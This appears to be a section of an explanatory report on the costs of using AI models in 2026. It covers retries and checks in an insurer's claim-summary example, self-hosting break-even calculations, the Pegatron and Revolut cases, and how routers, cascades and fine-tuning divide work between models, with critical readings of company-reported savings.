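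The insurer's attempts also cost little compared with a $2 check: 8 cents each with Fable 5.2 and a tenth of a cent with GPT-6 Luna. Checking all 100,000 summaries would cost $200,000 a month, 25 times the bill for Fable. If 95% of Fable's summaries pass, Luna costs the same per finished summary when about 91% of its summaries pass. It would be hard to tell 91% from 95% in a trial on 300 old claims, so the insurer would want a thousand or more.

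### Errors that repeat and errors that nobody catches

Retries are often not independent, since whatever confused a model the first time is still in the input. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, four proprietary and five open-weight, 2,005 decisions about cancer treatment. On 42.1% of them, no model gave the correct answer. Some of those failures are doubtful, because 419 of the decisions came from published case reports, which favour unusual treatments, and the correct answer was whatever the doctor in the report had done. But the remaining decisions follow standard guidelines, and on 35.7% of those, every model was still wrong. If the models' errors were independent, they would all fail that often only if each model was right about 11% of the time. The study did not measure repeated attempts by one model,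 but those probably have even more in common than attempts by different models.

When a retry cannot succeed, a person has to do the work. Suppose a handler takes 20 minutes to rewrite each failed summary, at a cost of $15. With one attempt and one check per task, the cheap model in the example then costs $8.10 per finished task, and the expensive one costs $3.25.

Checks also miss errors. A $2 check pays for less than three minutes of a handler's time, which is too short to read a 6,000-word file. The handler will notice a garbled summary, but probably not one that omits a line from the doctor's report. Suppose checks catch nine failures in ten, and each one they miss costs the insurer an average of $50 in complaints, corrections and wrongly paid claims. Missed failures then add about $3 to the cost of each task with the cheap model and about $0.25 with the expensive one.

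| Assumption | Cheap model ($0.10, 60%) | Expensive model ($0.50, 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free check that catches every failure | $0.17 | $0.53 |
| $2 check that catches every failure | $3.50 | $2.63 |
| $2 check, then a handler does the failed tasks for $15 | $8.10 | $3.25 |
| $2 check that misses one failure in ten, at $50 each | $6.41 | $2.88 |
| No check, with every failure costing $50 | $20.10 | $3.00 |

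Without checks, the expensive model is cheaper overall once an average error costs more than $1.14. These results all depend on the 35-point difference in success rates. If the cheap model succeeded 93% of the time, it would cost $2.26 per task with a $2 check, less than the expensive model's $2.63. The insurer may well find a gap that small between the models on claims for burst pipes and dented doors.

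### Why bills rose while prices fell

The price of a given level of ability fell quickly in 2026. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, outscored September's GPT-6 Astra on the LifeVal test at about a seventh of the cost. Ramp's average price per token also fell by about two-fifths between March and September, but many companies' bills still grew.

In January the dating app Tinder expected to spend about $1 million a year on AI, based on its usage at the time. By July that projection had reached $10 million, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a Financial Times report. Tinder's technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, did not want another tenfold rise, and the company began moving some requests to open-weight models. Kuruvila thought the frontier models were already good enough for about 90% of Tinder's tasks.

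Agents probably explain much of the growth at companies like this. Costa estimates that an agent uses about seven times as many tokens as a single request for the same job. At that rate, a company that moved its existing work to agents and then increased the amount of work by 43% would use about ten times as many tokens. Companies that always buy the newest model also miss much of the fall in prices, because the savings go to those willing to use models only as capable as the best ones were a few months earlier.

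In a survey of 500 finance leaders that Costa cites, 79% said their organisations had overspent their AI budgets in the past year. Organisations that rated their own cost management as advanced overspent more often than beginners (89% against 69%) and by a larger average margin (30.9% against 16.1%). Costa's explanation is that experienced organisations use more AI and budget for it as they do for cloud servers. Cloud costs depend on how much capacity a company sets up, whereas token costs depend on what the model does and can change overnight when one set of instructions is edited. The advanced group may also measure its overspending better. A separate survey of 372 companies found that 80% missed their forecasts for AI infrastructure by more than 25%. Companies that sell cost-management tools took part in both surveys, so the percentages may be too high.

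Uber's technology chief said in May that the company had used up its AI budget for all of 2026 by April, after giving AI coding agents to about 5,000 engineers. The heaviest users cost $500 to $2,000 each per month. Uber then capped spending on these tools at $1,500 per employee per month, which would total about $90 million a year if all those engineers reached the cap.

AT&T, the American telecoms company, processes about 45 billion tokens a day, according to 机器之心. At that volume, saving $1 per million tokens would be worth over $16 million a year. The company runs about 40% of its AI work on open-weight models and plans to reach 70% within a year.

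### Price cuts from the American labs

OpenAI responded in September with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, priced at half as much as their predecessors or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Luna costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, while its predecessor was listed at $1 and $6 in July. OpenAI attributed the cuts to better inference and caching.

Price cuts for the most expensive models followed in November. OpenAI cut Astra's input and output prices by 20% and its cached-input price by 60%. Anthropic cut Fable's input price from $10 to $8 and its output price from $50 to $40, matching Astra's. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI also promises better results with fewer output tokens, which would lower the cost per task further.

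Speakers at a conference held by the technology news site The Information said that open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI were helping them control costs while getting as much or more from AI, according to the site's article *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*. Ramp's customers barely increased their spending on tokens in October, which fits this account, but one month of data is too little to show that bills have stopped growing.

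### Will low Chinese prices last?

DeepSeek's price history is a reason to doubt that low prices will last. V4-Pro came out in April at $3.48 per million output tokens, according to Apidog, which sells software for testing APIs. In May DeepSeek announced a "permanent" 75% discount, which started a price war among Chinese vendors (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). The discount brought the price to $0.87 but lasted about three months. Since mid-August the peak price for output has been $3.96, higher than at launch, though input at $1.32 is still below its launch price of $1.74. The insurer's monthly bill at peak hours would have risen from about $383 to $1,214.

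Some of the reasons Gordon gives for low Chinese prices should last. Electricity is cheaper in China than in much of the United States, a shortage of advanced chips has pushed Chinese developers to use computing power efficiently, and their recent models can run on cheaper local chips. But Chinese companies also accept thin profit margins to win customers, and that can end whenever investors lose patience. Rai reports that DeepSeek was raising money and preparing to go public when it increased its prices. DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more reasonably, which suggests it was short of computing power at busy times.

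Published weights limit how far such prices can rise, because other companies can run the same model. Doubleword, a hosting firm, sells the August version of V4-Pro at DeepSeek's peak prices, and at half those prices for batches that take up to 24 hours. The exception is cached input, for which it charges $0.13, three times DeepSeek's peak rate, so a customer whose agents use a lot of cached input would pay more there. The matching prices could mean that $3.96 is close to what the service costs to run, or just that Doubleword copied DeepSeek's prices.

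The insurer could budget for DeepSeek's current peak price and treat anything lower as a temporary discount. Competition between hosts protects the insurer from price rises only on versions whose weights are already public. If DeepSeek stopped publishing the weights of its newest models, customers would have to pay its price for them or stay with an older model.

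## When is it cheaper to run a model on one's own hardware?

A company that downloads a model's weights can run the model itself instead of using a hosting firm. It then pays for machines instead of tokens, and the machines cost the same whether they are busy or idle. The insurer's bill would hardly change with the number of claims, whereas a hosting firm's bill would grow with each one.

### The costs of self-hosting

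AI chips are the most expensive part of the hardware. The consultancy IntuitionLabs cites 2026 guide prices of $30,000 to $50,000 for a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, and $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight of the older H100s. Renting avoids this outlay, but the median posted price for the newest chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The price for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60 over the same period. Renters also had trouble finding any chips in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

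An owner also pays for electricity and cooling. Peng, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, estimate these at $813 over 28 days for four B200 GPUs at Taiwanese prices. All three work at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer.

Someone also has to install, tune and repair the model. Peng and colleagues put the cost of one engineer at $3,125 a month, or roughly $30 for each of about 100 developers. An insurer with a single summarising system would have to cover the engineer's full cost.

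Upgrades are harder to budget for, because a newer model may not fit on the old machines and buyers have to guess how large models will be in three years' time. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, has 753 billion weights and takes up about 1.5 terabytes uncompressed, roughly the entire memory of eight B200 chips. Pegatron runs a compressed version on four.

### The break-even volume

The simplest test divides the fixed cost by the price of the alternative:

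**break-even volume (millions of tokens a month) = monthly hosting cost ÷ API price per million tokens**

Suppose the insurer would spend $40,000 a month to run the model itself. Eight of the newest chips running day and night cost about $31,800 at November's median rent, which leaves about $8,000 for staff and everything else. The insurer would break even at about 13 billion tokens a month if the API price were $3 per million tokens, and at about 70 billion if it were $0.57, which is what one Pegatron developer effectively paid for Claude with heavy caching.

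| API price per million tokens | Where the price comes from | Break-even volume per month | Tokens per second, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.52 | Claude Fable 5.2 on the insurer's files | 4.2 billion | 1,600 |
| $3.00 | Assumed | 13 billion | 5,100 |
| $0.57 | Claude Opus with heavy caching | 70 billion | 27,000 |
| $0.12 | GPT-6 Luna on the insurer's files | 336 billion | 128,000 |

The insurer uses 840 million tokens. It would need five times as many claims to break even against Fable, and 400 times as many against Luna.

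The formula assumes that the machines can process the break-even volume and that the self-hosted model does the work equally well. In *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking*, Olympio, Servera Bondroit and colleagues (2026) tested the first assumption for small models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They rented one A100, an older Nvidia chip, for about $2,241 a month. To break even, they would have to process 3.7 billion tokens a month against an API price of $0.60 per million tokens, or 14.9 billion against $0.15. They estimated the chip's capacity at 288 million tokens a month. They suggest that a larger deployment might change the result, but adding chips raises cost and capacity together, so it can't close a gap this large.

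Their capacity figure looks too low, though. In the same tests, 200 simultaneous users each received more than 20 tokens a second, which comes to over 7 billion tokens a month at the 70% use they assume. At that volume, running the model on one's own hardware is cheaper than the $0.60 API but not the $0.15 one.

### What idle chips do to the price

The cost per token of running a model on one's own hardware depends on how busy the chips are. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on one H100 chip at $6.98 an hour and varied how often requests arrived. A million output tokens cost $7.60 at one request per second, $0.79 at ten per second and $0.31 at full load. A larger model on two chips cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request per second, slightly more than the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Patil switched caching off, and using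 it would lower these costs. For the small model, Patil also assumed that another user paid for the server's second chip. Paying for both chips would double that model's costs.

The insurer's 100,000 files arrive every 26 seconds on average, far below the lightest load that Patil tested. A machine reserved for them would sit idle most of the month. But summaries can wait, so the insurer could save up the files and rent a chip only for as long as it takes to process them. At full load, Patil's chip processed nearly 19,000 tokens a second, counting input and output. If it ran as fast on the insurer's longer files, 840 million tokens would take about 12 and a half hours and cost about $90. GPT-6 Luna would cost $100 for the same work, and the insurer wouldn't need an engineer to run it.

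### A 2025 estimate and today's prices

In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) estimated how many months a company needs to recover the price of its chips. They matched nine open-weight models with five proprietary ones. For each pair, they added the price of the chips to the cost of electricity for running them in office hours, then compared the total with the API bill for as many tokens as the chips could produce. They assumed $2,000 for an RTX 5090, a gaming chip, and $15,000 for an A100.

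| Size of open-weight model | Cost of chips | Break-even against Claude 4 Opus ($15 input, $75 output) | Break-even against GPT-5 ($1.25 input, $10 output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (24 to 32 billion weights) | $2,000 | 0.3 to 0.4 months | 2.3 to 3 months |
| Medium (70 to 120 billion) | $15,000 to $30,000 | 2.3 to 4.3 months | 18 to 34 months |
| Large (235 billion to 1 trillion) | $60,000 to $240,000 | 4.3 to 8.7 months | 34 to 69 months |

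These times are too short for most companies. The hardware cost covers only the chips, not the servers around them, and the running cost leaves out staff. The method also assumes that the hardware is fully used throughout working hours, which Patil criticises. It counts two-thirds of tokens as output, which costs more than input, whereas about 95% of the insurer's tokens are input. On the insurer's mix, GPT-5 would have cost $1.67 per million tokens, not the $7.08 the method implies. Chips process input faster than they generate output, which offsets part of that difference.

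Pan and colleagues describe large models as viable from about 50 million tokens a month, but their own table doesn't support this. In the table, the chips for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 pay for themselves in 8.7 months, assuming about 507 million tokens a month. At 50 million, they would take more than seven years, even compared with paying for Claude 4 Opus.

API prices have since fallen, which weakens the case for self-hosting. By mid-2026 Anthropic charged $5 and $25 per million input and output tokens for Opus, a third of the price in the study, and that alone lengthens Kimi-K2's break-even time from 8.7 months to about 26. At GPT-6 Luna's price, the API bill for Kimi-K2's entire monthly output would be $186, while the electricity for the chips would cost $169, so an organisation would in practice never recover the $240,000 it spent on hardware.

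### Two months at Pegatron

Peng and colleagues measured what the 2025 study had to assume. Peng, the only developer in their study, worked on the code of an internal AI platform for two 28-day periods. In the first, from 11 May to 7 June 2026, Peng used Claude Opus 4.7 and then 4.8 through Anthropic's API, with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In the second, Peng used GLM-5.1 and then GLM-5.2 on Pegatron's own chips, with the open-source agent Opencode. The code went through the same automatic tests and human reviews in both periods.

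Claude processed 15.3 billion tokens, with an average of about 480,000 input tokens per request. The cache supplied 99.3% of that input at a tenth of the normal price. The bill was $8,785, or $0.57 per million tokens. It would have been about $77,000 without caching.

GLM processed 906 million tokens, with 86.4% of its input coming from cache. Pegatron had no per-token bill, so Peng and colleagues priced four B200s at $4 per chip per hour. They charged the developer for 160 hours, a standard working month, on shared hardware and for all 672 hours of the 28 days on reserved hardware.

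They then added the cost of repairs. They counted a commit (a saved set of changes to a program's code) as a repair if its message contained a word such as "fix" or "bug". With GLM, 275 of 367 commits were repairs (74.9%), against 113 of 246 with Claude (45.9%). They assumed that each repair took a developer 15 minutes, at $35 an hour.

| | Claude through the API | GLM, shared hardware | GLM, reserved hardware |
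|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $0.57 | $2.83 | $11.87 |
| API or chip cost | $8,785 | $2,560 | $10,752 |
| Power, engineer and space | none | $893 | $893 |
| Developer's time on repairs | $989 | $2,406 | $2,406 |
| Total for 28 days | $9,774 | $5,859 | $14,051 |
| Compared with Claude | | 40.1% cheaper | 43.8% dearer |

### Why the dearer token gave the cheaper total

Each GLM token on shared hardware cost five times as much as a Claude token, but Claude used 17 times as many tokens. The $2.83 is $2,560 of chip time divided by the number of tokens one developer used, not a set price. If the developer had used twice as many tokens in the same hours, that figure would have halved and the bill would have stayed the same.

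The saving depends on why Claude used so many tokens, which the study cannot show because the model and the coding tool changed together. At the Claude prices of the time, GLM's 906 million tokens would have cost about $1,280, half the charge for shared chips.

Peng and colleagues also left out a cheaper option, which was to use GLM-5.2 through an API. They list its API price as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens. Without a caching discount, the same tokens would again have cost about $1,280, compared with $3,453 for the chips, power and staff to run the model in-house. Pegatron's saving came from using GLM with Opencode, and running the model in-house reduced that saving. A company that cannot send its code outside might pay the difference anyway.

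### How well the result holds up

Peng and colleagues say that the 160 hours are a billing convention, since both coding agents also ran unattended around the clock. The local model stays cheaper until the developer's share reaches about 405 of the 672 hours. When they varied wages, rents and repair time, the saving on shared hardware ranged from 9% to 56%, while reserved hardware always cost more than Claude. The highest rent they tried was $6 per chip. Akash Network, a cloud computing marketplace, quotes a median of $6.22 for the B200 in August, which would cut the 40.1% saving to about 26%.

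The use of Taiwanese wages matters more for a European reader. If each repair took half an hour of a developer's time at $70 an hour, the extra repairs would cost about $5,700 and eliminate the saving.

Claude has also become cheaper to use this way. Anthropic charged $0.50 per million cached tokens for Opus and charges $0.20 for Fable 5.2. At Fable's prices, the same tokens would cost about $4,900, if writing to the cache still costs 25% more than ordinary input. Including repairs, Claude's total would be about $5,900, about the same as the shared hardware. A large customer with a negotiated discount of about 45% on Opus prices would already have paid about that much.

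A monthly total also doesn't measure how much useful work got done. Excluding repairs, there were 133 commits in Claude's period and 92 in GLM's. Each useful commit therefore cost $73 with Claude and $64 with GLM on shared hardware, a saving of 13%. But commits are a crude measure, and the two periods added similar amounts of code.

The study's design weakens its comparison of quality more than its cost calculations. Peng knew what the study was testing and wrote the commit messages that it counts. The order of the models was not randomised, so GLM was used after four weeks of practice with the code, but also after the code had grown by about 90,000 lines. The tools also differed. Claude Code is made by the same company as Claude, while Opencode has to work with many models. Pegatron tested only ready-made compressed versions of GLM, with about 4.5 bits per weight. On a public coding test,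 GLM-5.2 scored 62.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%, so some of the much larger gap in repairs may come from the compression or the tool.

Even so, GLM probably needed more repairs. Large changes made up 35.0% of the commits in Claude's period and 23.4% in GLM's, but among changes of similar size, the odds that a commit was a repair were still 2.6 to 4.9 times higher with GLM. Much of Claude's repair work was maintaining the testing system rather than fixing the model's mistakes. The longest unbroken run of repairs grew from 18 commits to 58. Two months of one developer's work cannot show how large the gap would be for other people, and Peng and colleagues propose a trial in which two groups of developers swap models halfway.

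### Replaying the work with both models

Peng and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if Pegatron had sent some changes to Claude and the rest to GLM. They pooled all 613 commits, sorted them by size, and assumed each model would keep the repair rate it had shown for that size.

| Who gets which changes | Share sent to Claude | Estimated total | Commits that are repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
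| Claude gets everything | 100% | $11,419 | 49.1% |
| Claude gets large and medium changes | 62.5% | $9,890 | 57.9% |
| Claude gets large changes only | 28.1% | $8,412 | 64.6% |
| GLM gets everything | 0% | $7,388 | 73.4% |

Each shift of work from Claude to GLM saved money but added repairs. GLM needed more repairs even on the smallest changes, so no mixture matched Claude's repair record. The middle rows probably understate the cost, because the replay reduces chip costs in proportion as GLM gets less work. That would happen only if other staff used the spare capacity. Results might also differ in actual routing, for instance if a task moves from one model to the other halfway.

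### Other cases from 2026

Revolut, a European digital bank, reports a much larger saving. AI Engineer's *Shipping like a startup, regulated like a bank* (2026) summarises an October talk by David Abitbol, who leads Revolut's AI operations. The bank serves GLM-5.3 to about 2,000 engineers on 56 Nvidia B200 GPUs, at about $0.30 per million tokens. Abitbol said the company spends about a tenth of what it used to pay Anthropic and OpenAI.

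Most of the difference between Revolut and Pegatron comes from how many people share each chip. Each Revolut chip serves about 36 engineers, whereas Pegatron's shared charge is equivalent to roughly one chip per developer. If Revolut pays November's median rent, its chips cost about $223,000 a month, and a cost of $0.30 per million tokens implies that they process about 740 billion tokens a month. Eight chips with the same load per chip would process over 100 billion, more than the 70 billion needed to break even against cached Claude.

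To reach this price, Revolut's engineers tuned the software on the same 56 chips until the wait for a first word fell from 14.26 seconds to 1.68, while requests rose by 76%. It is unclear from the talk whether the $0.30 per million tokens includes their pay. Part of the old bill was waste, since some engineers had been spending $1,000 to $10,000 a month with little result, according to BigGo Finance's *Revolut's David Abitbol Says Self-Hosted GLM Models Cut AI Coding Costs 90%* (2026). If Revolut had been paying $0.57 per million tokens for cached Claude, its own tokens would have been only 47% cheaper.

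The saving is smaller when the model stays the same. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of open-weight models, reports that self-hosting GLM-5.2 saved 19.7% compared with using outside hosting firms. This is probably a better guide to what a company gains by running the machines itself, since model quality does not change. It also suggests that Revolut could have got much of its saving from a hosting firm.

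Savings look larger when the hardware is always busy. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), models cost between half and one twenty-sixth as much to run on a server with eight Nvidia B300s as through a cloud API. One run of a standard knowledge test with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B cost $6.85 on the server and $92.07 through the API. Small, specialised models can save even more per token. *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) describes an 8-billion-weight model, fine-tuned for $50 to $80, that cost about a sixty-fifth as much per token as Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the A100 that runs it costs $2.50 an hour, or about $1,800 a month, however little the model is used.

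Small firms save little in absolute terms. The start-up in *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) spent $325 a month on commercial AI and moved $88 to $117 of that work to its own machine, which cost $10 to $30 a month to run. Two or three hours of an engineer's time would cancel the monthly saving, and the team spent longer than that on networking and monitoring. At the software company Tilt (2026), an engineer replaced Claude with an open-weight model on a laptop for a week and got less done. The engineer also found that Claude had been enforcing the team's coding standards without anyone noticing.

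Consumer chips are the cheapest way to start running a model on one's own hardware, if a small model will do. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) gives costs as low as $0.001 per million tokens on an RTX 5090, but that covers only electricity, and the hardware adds $0.01 to $0.05. At one million tokens a day, the card would take 24 years to pay for itself. The insurer uses about 28 million tokens a day. At the paper's rate of $0.03 per million for 8,000-token documents, its electricity would cost about $25 a month. If one card could keep up, and its model wrote summaries as good as Luna's, the insurer would save $75 a month before paying anyone to maintain it.

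## How do organisations divide work between expensive and cheap models?

At December prices, the insurer would pay $8,000 a month to have Claude Fable 5.2 summarise every claims file, and $100 to have GPT-6 Luna do it. If Luna summarises burst-pipe claims well but makes mistakes with doctors' reports, the insurer could give each model the files it handles well. A router predicts which model each file needs. A cascade gives every file to the cheap model first, then sends the expensive model any file whose summary fails a check. Fine-tuning trains a small model on one task until it does that task about as well as a large one.

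### Routers

A router is a small program that reads a request before any large model does and chooses which model will answer it. Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) built an influential early one in *RouteLLM*. They started with 65,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From these they trained a predictor to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. The operator sets a threshold for this probability. Questions at or above the threshold go to the strong model and the rest go to the weak one, so raising it lowers the bill by sending more questions to the weak model.

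Ong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4, at about $24.70 per million tokens, as their strong model and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model, at $0.24, as their weak one. On MT Bench, a test of 160 open-ended questions, their best router reached 95% of GPT-4's score while sending it 13.4% of the questions. They report a 3.66-fold saving compared with a router that picks models at random. Compared with using GPT-4 for everything, the saving is about 86%. The test also made the weak model look stronger than it is, since the published scores imply that Mixtral alone would have reached about 89% of GPT-4's score.

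Savings were much smaller on other tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, a router had to send GPT-4 70% of the questions to close 80% of the gap between the two models. Routers trained only on Chatbot Arena votes did little better than choosing a model at random. Adding about 1,500 exam questions with known answers, under 2% of the training data, helped. To close half the gap, the share of questions sent to GPT-4 fell from 45% to 35%. A company that buys a ready-made router will therefore probably need to train it on its own requests.

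Newer comparisons are less favourable to routers. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that choose among 13 leading models. The best router matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the most accurate single model, at 31.7% lower cost. Several never matched it at any price, and OpenRouter's commercial router, which used its own pool of models, scored 24.7% lower. However, the benchmark left out tests that the leading models had already mastered. Routine office work probably resembles the omitted tests more, so routing it may bring larger savings.

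Routers may not get better soon. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. All of them fell at least 10 points short of a perfect router. One of the best simply looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did well on them. Lu and colleagues think routers mostly learn which model is better in general, rather than which one will get a particular question right. Ten times as much training data and other improvements together added only 1.24 points.

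Sorting work by type may capture most of the gain that routers achieve. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that in LLMRouterBench's separate test of small models, the best single model averaged 68.0%, the best router 71.9% and a perfect router 91.6%. Giving each set of questions to the model that did best on it averaged 73.1%, though those models were chosen after the results were known. The insurer already labels its claims as motor, property or injury, so it could use a fixed rule to choose a model for each type, without a predictor.

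The models must also differ a lot in price for routing to save much money. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) simulated routing among last summer's frontier models and found that choosing the cheapest model within one point of the best saved only about 5%.

### Cascades

A router has to choose before it has seen an answer. A cascade looks at the cheap model's answer first. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, introduced the method for commercial language models. In one of their tests, models read news headlines and decided which way the price of gold had moved. The cascade worked as follows:

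1. GPT-J, a small and very cheap model, answered first.
2. A much smaller scoring model, trained on headlines with known answers, rated the answer between 0 and 1. The cascade kept answers that scored above 0.96.
3. The remaining headlines went to a second cheap model, J1-L, and the cascade kept its answers if they scored above 0.37.
4. GPT-4 answered whatever was left.

The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheap models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. The better-known 98% saving comes from the same test at a different setting, where the cascade only had to match GPT-4's accuracy and did so for $0.60 instead of $33.10. The saving at matched accuracy was 73% on a legal task and 59% on reading comprehension.

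Chen and colleagues warn that the scoring model needs labelled examples that resemble the real work. These are easy to get for headlines, which each have one right answer out of four, but the insurer would find it much harder to train a scorer for half-page summaries, which have no single right answer. In Li and colleagues' broader test, FrugalGPT's method struggled to save money without losing accuracy.

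The cost of a two-model cascade is simple to work out:

**average cost = price of a cheap attempt + share passed on × price of an expensive attempt**

Suppose an attempt costs 5 units on the cheap model and 100 on the expensive one, and the cascade passes 30% of requests on to the expensive model. The average cost per request is 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35 units, 65% less than sending every request to the expensive model. The cascade is cheaper as long as it passes on fewer than 95% of requests. But each request it passes on incurs both costs, so it saves little when the cheap model often fails, as *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out.

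The formula leaves out the cost of the check. A tiny scoring model costs almost nothing, but some cascades use the expensive model as the checker. That would be a mistake on the insurer's files, because reading the file accounts for 80% of Fable's price, so the average cost would be at least 85 before Fable rewrote any summaries.

### When the check misses errors

A check that misses errors makes the cascade look cheaper. Suppose the cheap model gets 300 of every 1,000 requests wrong, the expensive model gets everything right, and the check never rejects a good answer. A check that catches every error sends 300 requests to the expensive model. Each error it misses saves one of those calls but leaves a wrong answer uncorrected.

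| Share of wrong answers the check misses | Requests passed on | Average cost | Wrong answers delivered per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 35 | 0 |
| 12% | 26.4% | 31.4 | 36 |
| 55% | 13.5% | 18.5 | 165 |

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how many of a cheap model's wrong answers a stronger model failed to catch. The share rose from 12% to 55% as the cheap model grew from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, probably because a better model's mistakes look more convincing. A stronger checking model missed fewer of the wrong answers.

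Rajput and colleagues also studied cascades that retrain the cheap model on the answers that the checker rejects, so that fewer requests need the expensive model each round. The cascade's dashboard showed a steady error rate of about 3% while the true rate reached 32%. A dashboard that relies on the checker counts every error the checker misses as a success. A company that watches only its dashboard would therefore see its bill falling and quality apparently holding steady.

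*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that adding checks from the same family of models helps less than it seems to, because they tend to miss the same errors. Three checks that each miss 40% of errors would together miss only 6.4% if they were independent, but this overlap could keep the figure much closer to 40%. The paper also advises testing a check on the cheap model's own mistakes, because a check that catches random errors may still miss those.

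Missed errors would cost the insurer far more than the models do. If the 100 units are the 8 cents that Fable costs per file, the cascade saves 5.2 cents a file, or $5,200 a month. At the $50 per missed error assumed earlier, about one extra wrong summary in every 1,000 would cancel that saving. If the check misses 55% of errors, the insurer would send out 16,500 wrong summaries a month, at a cost of $825,000.

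### Fine-tuning a small model

Fine-tuning suits a task that an organisation does many thousands of times in the same way. In the method Chen and colleagues describe, the organisation collects an expensive model's answers to a sample of real requests, trains a smaller model on them, and then sends new requests to the smaller model. Because the smaller model has been trained on the task, it often needs shorter instructions, which makes it faster and cheaper still.

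Running the small model usually costs more than training it. At about $1,800 a month for a rented chip, as in the earlier example, the insurer would save money by replacing Fable with such a model but lose money by replacing Luna. It would also have to retrain and retest the model whenever its claims form or house style changed.

Some tasks need no language model. AT&T found seven uses of generative AI, mostly sorting things into fixed categories, that it could hand to older, cheaper kinds of machine learning, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy*. Sending support tickets to the right department is a task of this kind.

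### AT&T

AT&T has published more about dividing its work than most companies, though the figures need some reconciling. It processed about 8 billion tokens a day in 2025 and 45 billion by the summer of 2026. Mark Austin, a vice president in its data office, told Fierce Network that the company ranks its 150 or so AI applications by tokens and cost, then looks for those that run on proprietary models more than a year old. Austin puts open models six to ten months behind the best proprietary ones, so they should have caught up with those older models. Applications on the older models account for about 25% of AT&T's tokens. For each one, the company either shortens the instructions, moves it to an open model, fine-tunes a model, or splits the work with a router.

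AT&T built its own router, which it tests on thousands of sample tasks. It has also fine-tuned Google's Gemma on telecoms documents to make a model called OTel. The company now uses only open models to summarise customer-service calls, according to Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*, and OTel helps find the causes of network faults. AT&T has evaluated Chinese models but uses American ones, including Gemma, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama.

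AT&T's executives have given several different figures for the router's results. Andy Markus, the chief data and AI officer, wrote about the router in *The Tokenomics Equation* (2026) and spoke to Dow Jones and the New York Times (Tan, 2026, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*). Austin spoke to Fierce Network and The Information. PYMNTS summarises The Information's report in *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026).

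| Source | Share on open models | Expected share | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markus, 23 July | Not given | Not given | "As much as 90%" of AI costs |
| Dow Jones, 12 August | 25% of all AI use | 70% to 80% over time | 80% to 90% in certain applications |
| PYMNTS, 20 August | 40% of employees' queries | 60% to 70% in the coming years | Up to 56% on coding and some other advanced tasks |
| Tan, 7 September | 20% of AI use by May, 40% by September | Perhaps 60% in the coming months | Up to 80% compared with earlier in the year |
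| Fierce Network, undated | 25% to 40% of tokens this year | 65% to 70% of tokens | Total cost roughly flat |

The targets are consistent if 60% is the next step and about 70% is the longer-term aim. The shares are harder to compare, even though the 25% and 40% figures appeared eight days apart, because the 25% covers the whole company and the 40% covers only employees' queries. Tan's figures, which rise from 20% to 40%, may mix these two measures.

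The router saved 56% on coding and other hard tasks, where some requests still go to expensive models. The 80% to 90% savings apply to particular applications, such as those that moved entirely to open models. Tan's "up to 80%" can't be a cut in AT&T's whole bill, because Austin said total costs were roughly flat. Even if open models were free, moving 40% of the work to them would save only about 40%, unless that work had been unusually expensive.

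The 80% saving makes sense as a fall in the cost per token. If the bill stayed flat while usage grew from 8 billion to 45 billion tokens a day, the average token became 82% cheaper. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the average price per token was falling for other companies too. AT&T's saving is therefore mostly extra spending it avoided as its usage grew, and only part of it comes from open models.

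All of these figures come from the two executives, and AT&T has not published the data behind them. Austin said quality on the routed tasks fell by only 2%, but the company has not publicly explained how it measured this. If an attempt used to cost 50 cents, the router saves 28 cents a task. If the 2% drop means two more failures in every 100 tasks, the saving would disappear once each extra failure cost $14, which is less than half an hour of a programmer's time.

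### Other companies

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in June that the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, Gordon reports. The figure is Coinbase's own and comes without a measure of quality.

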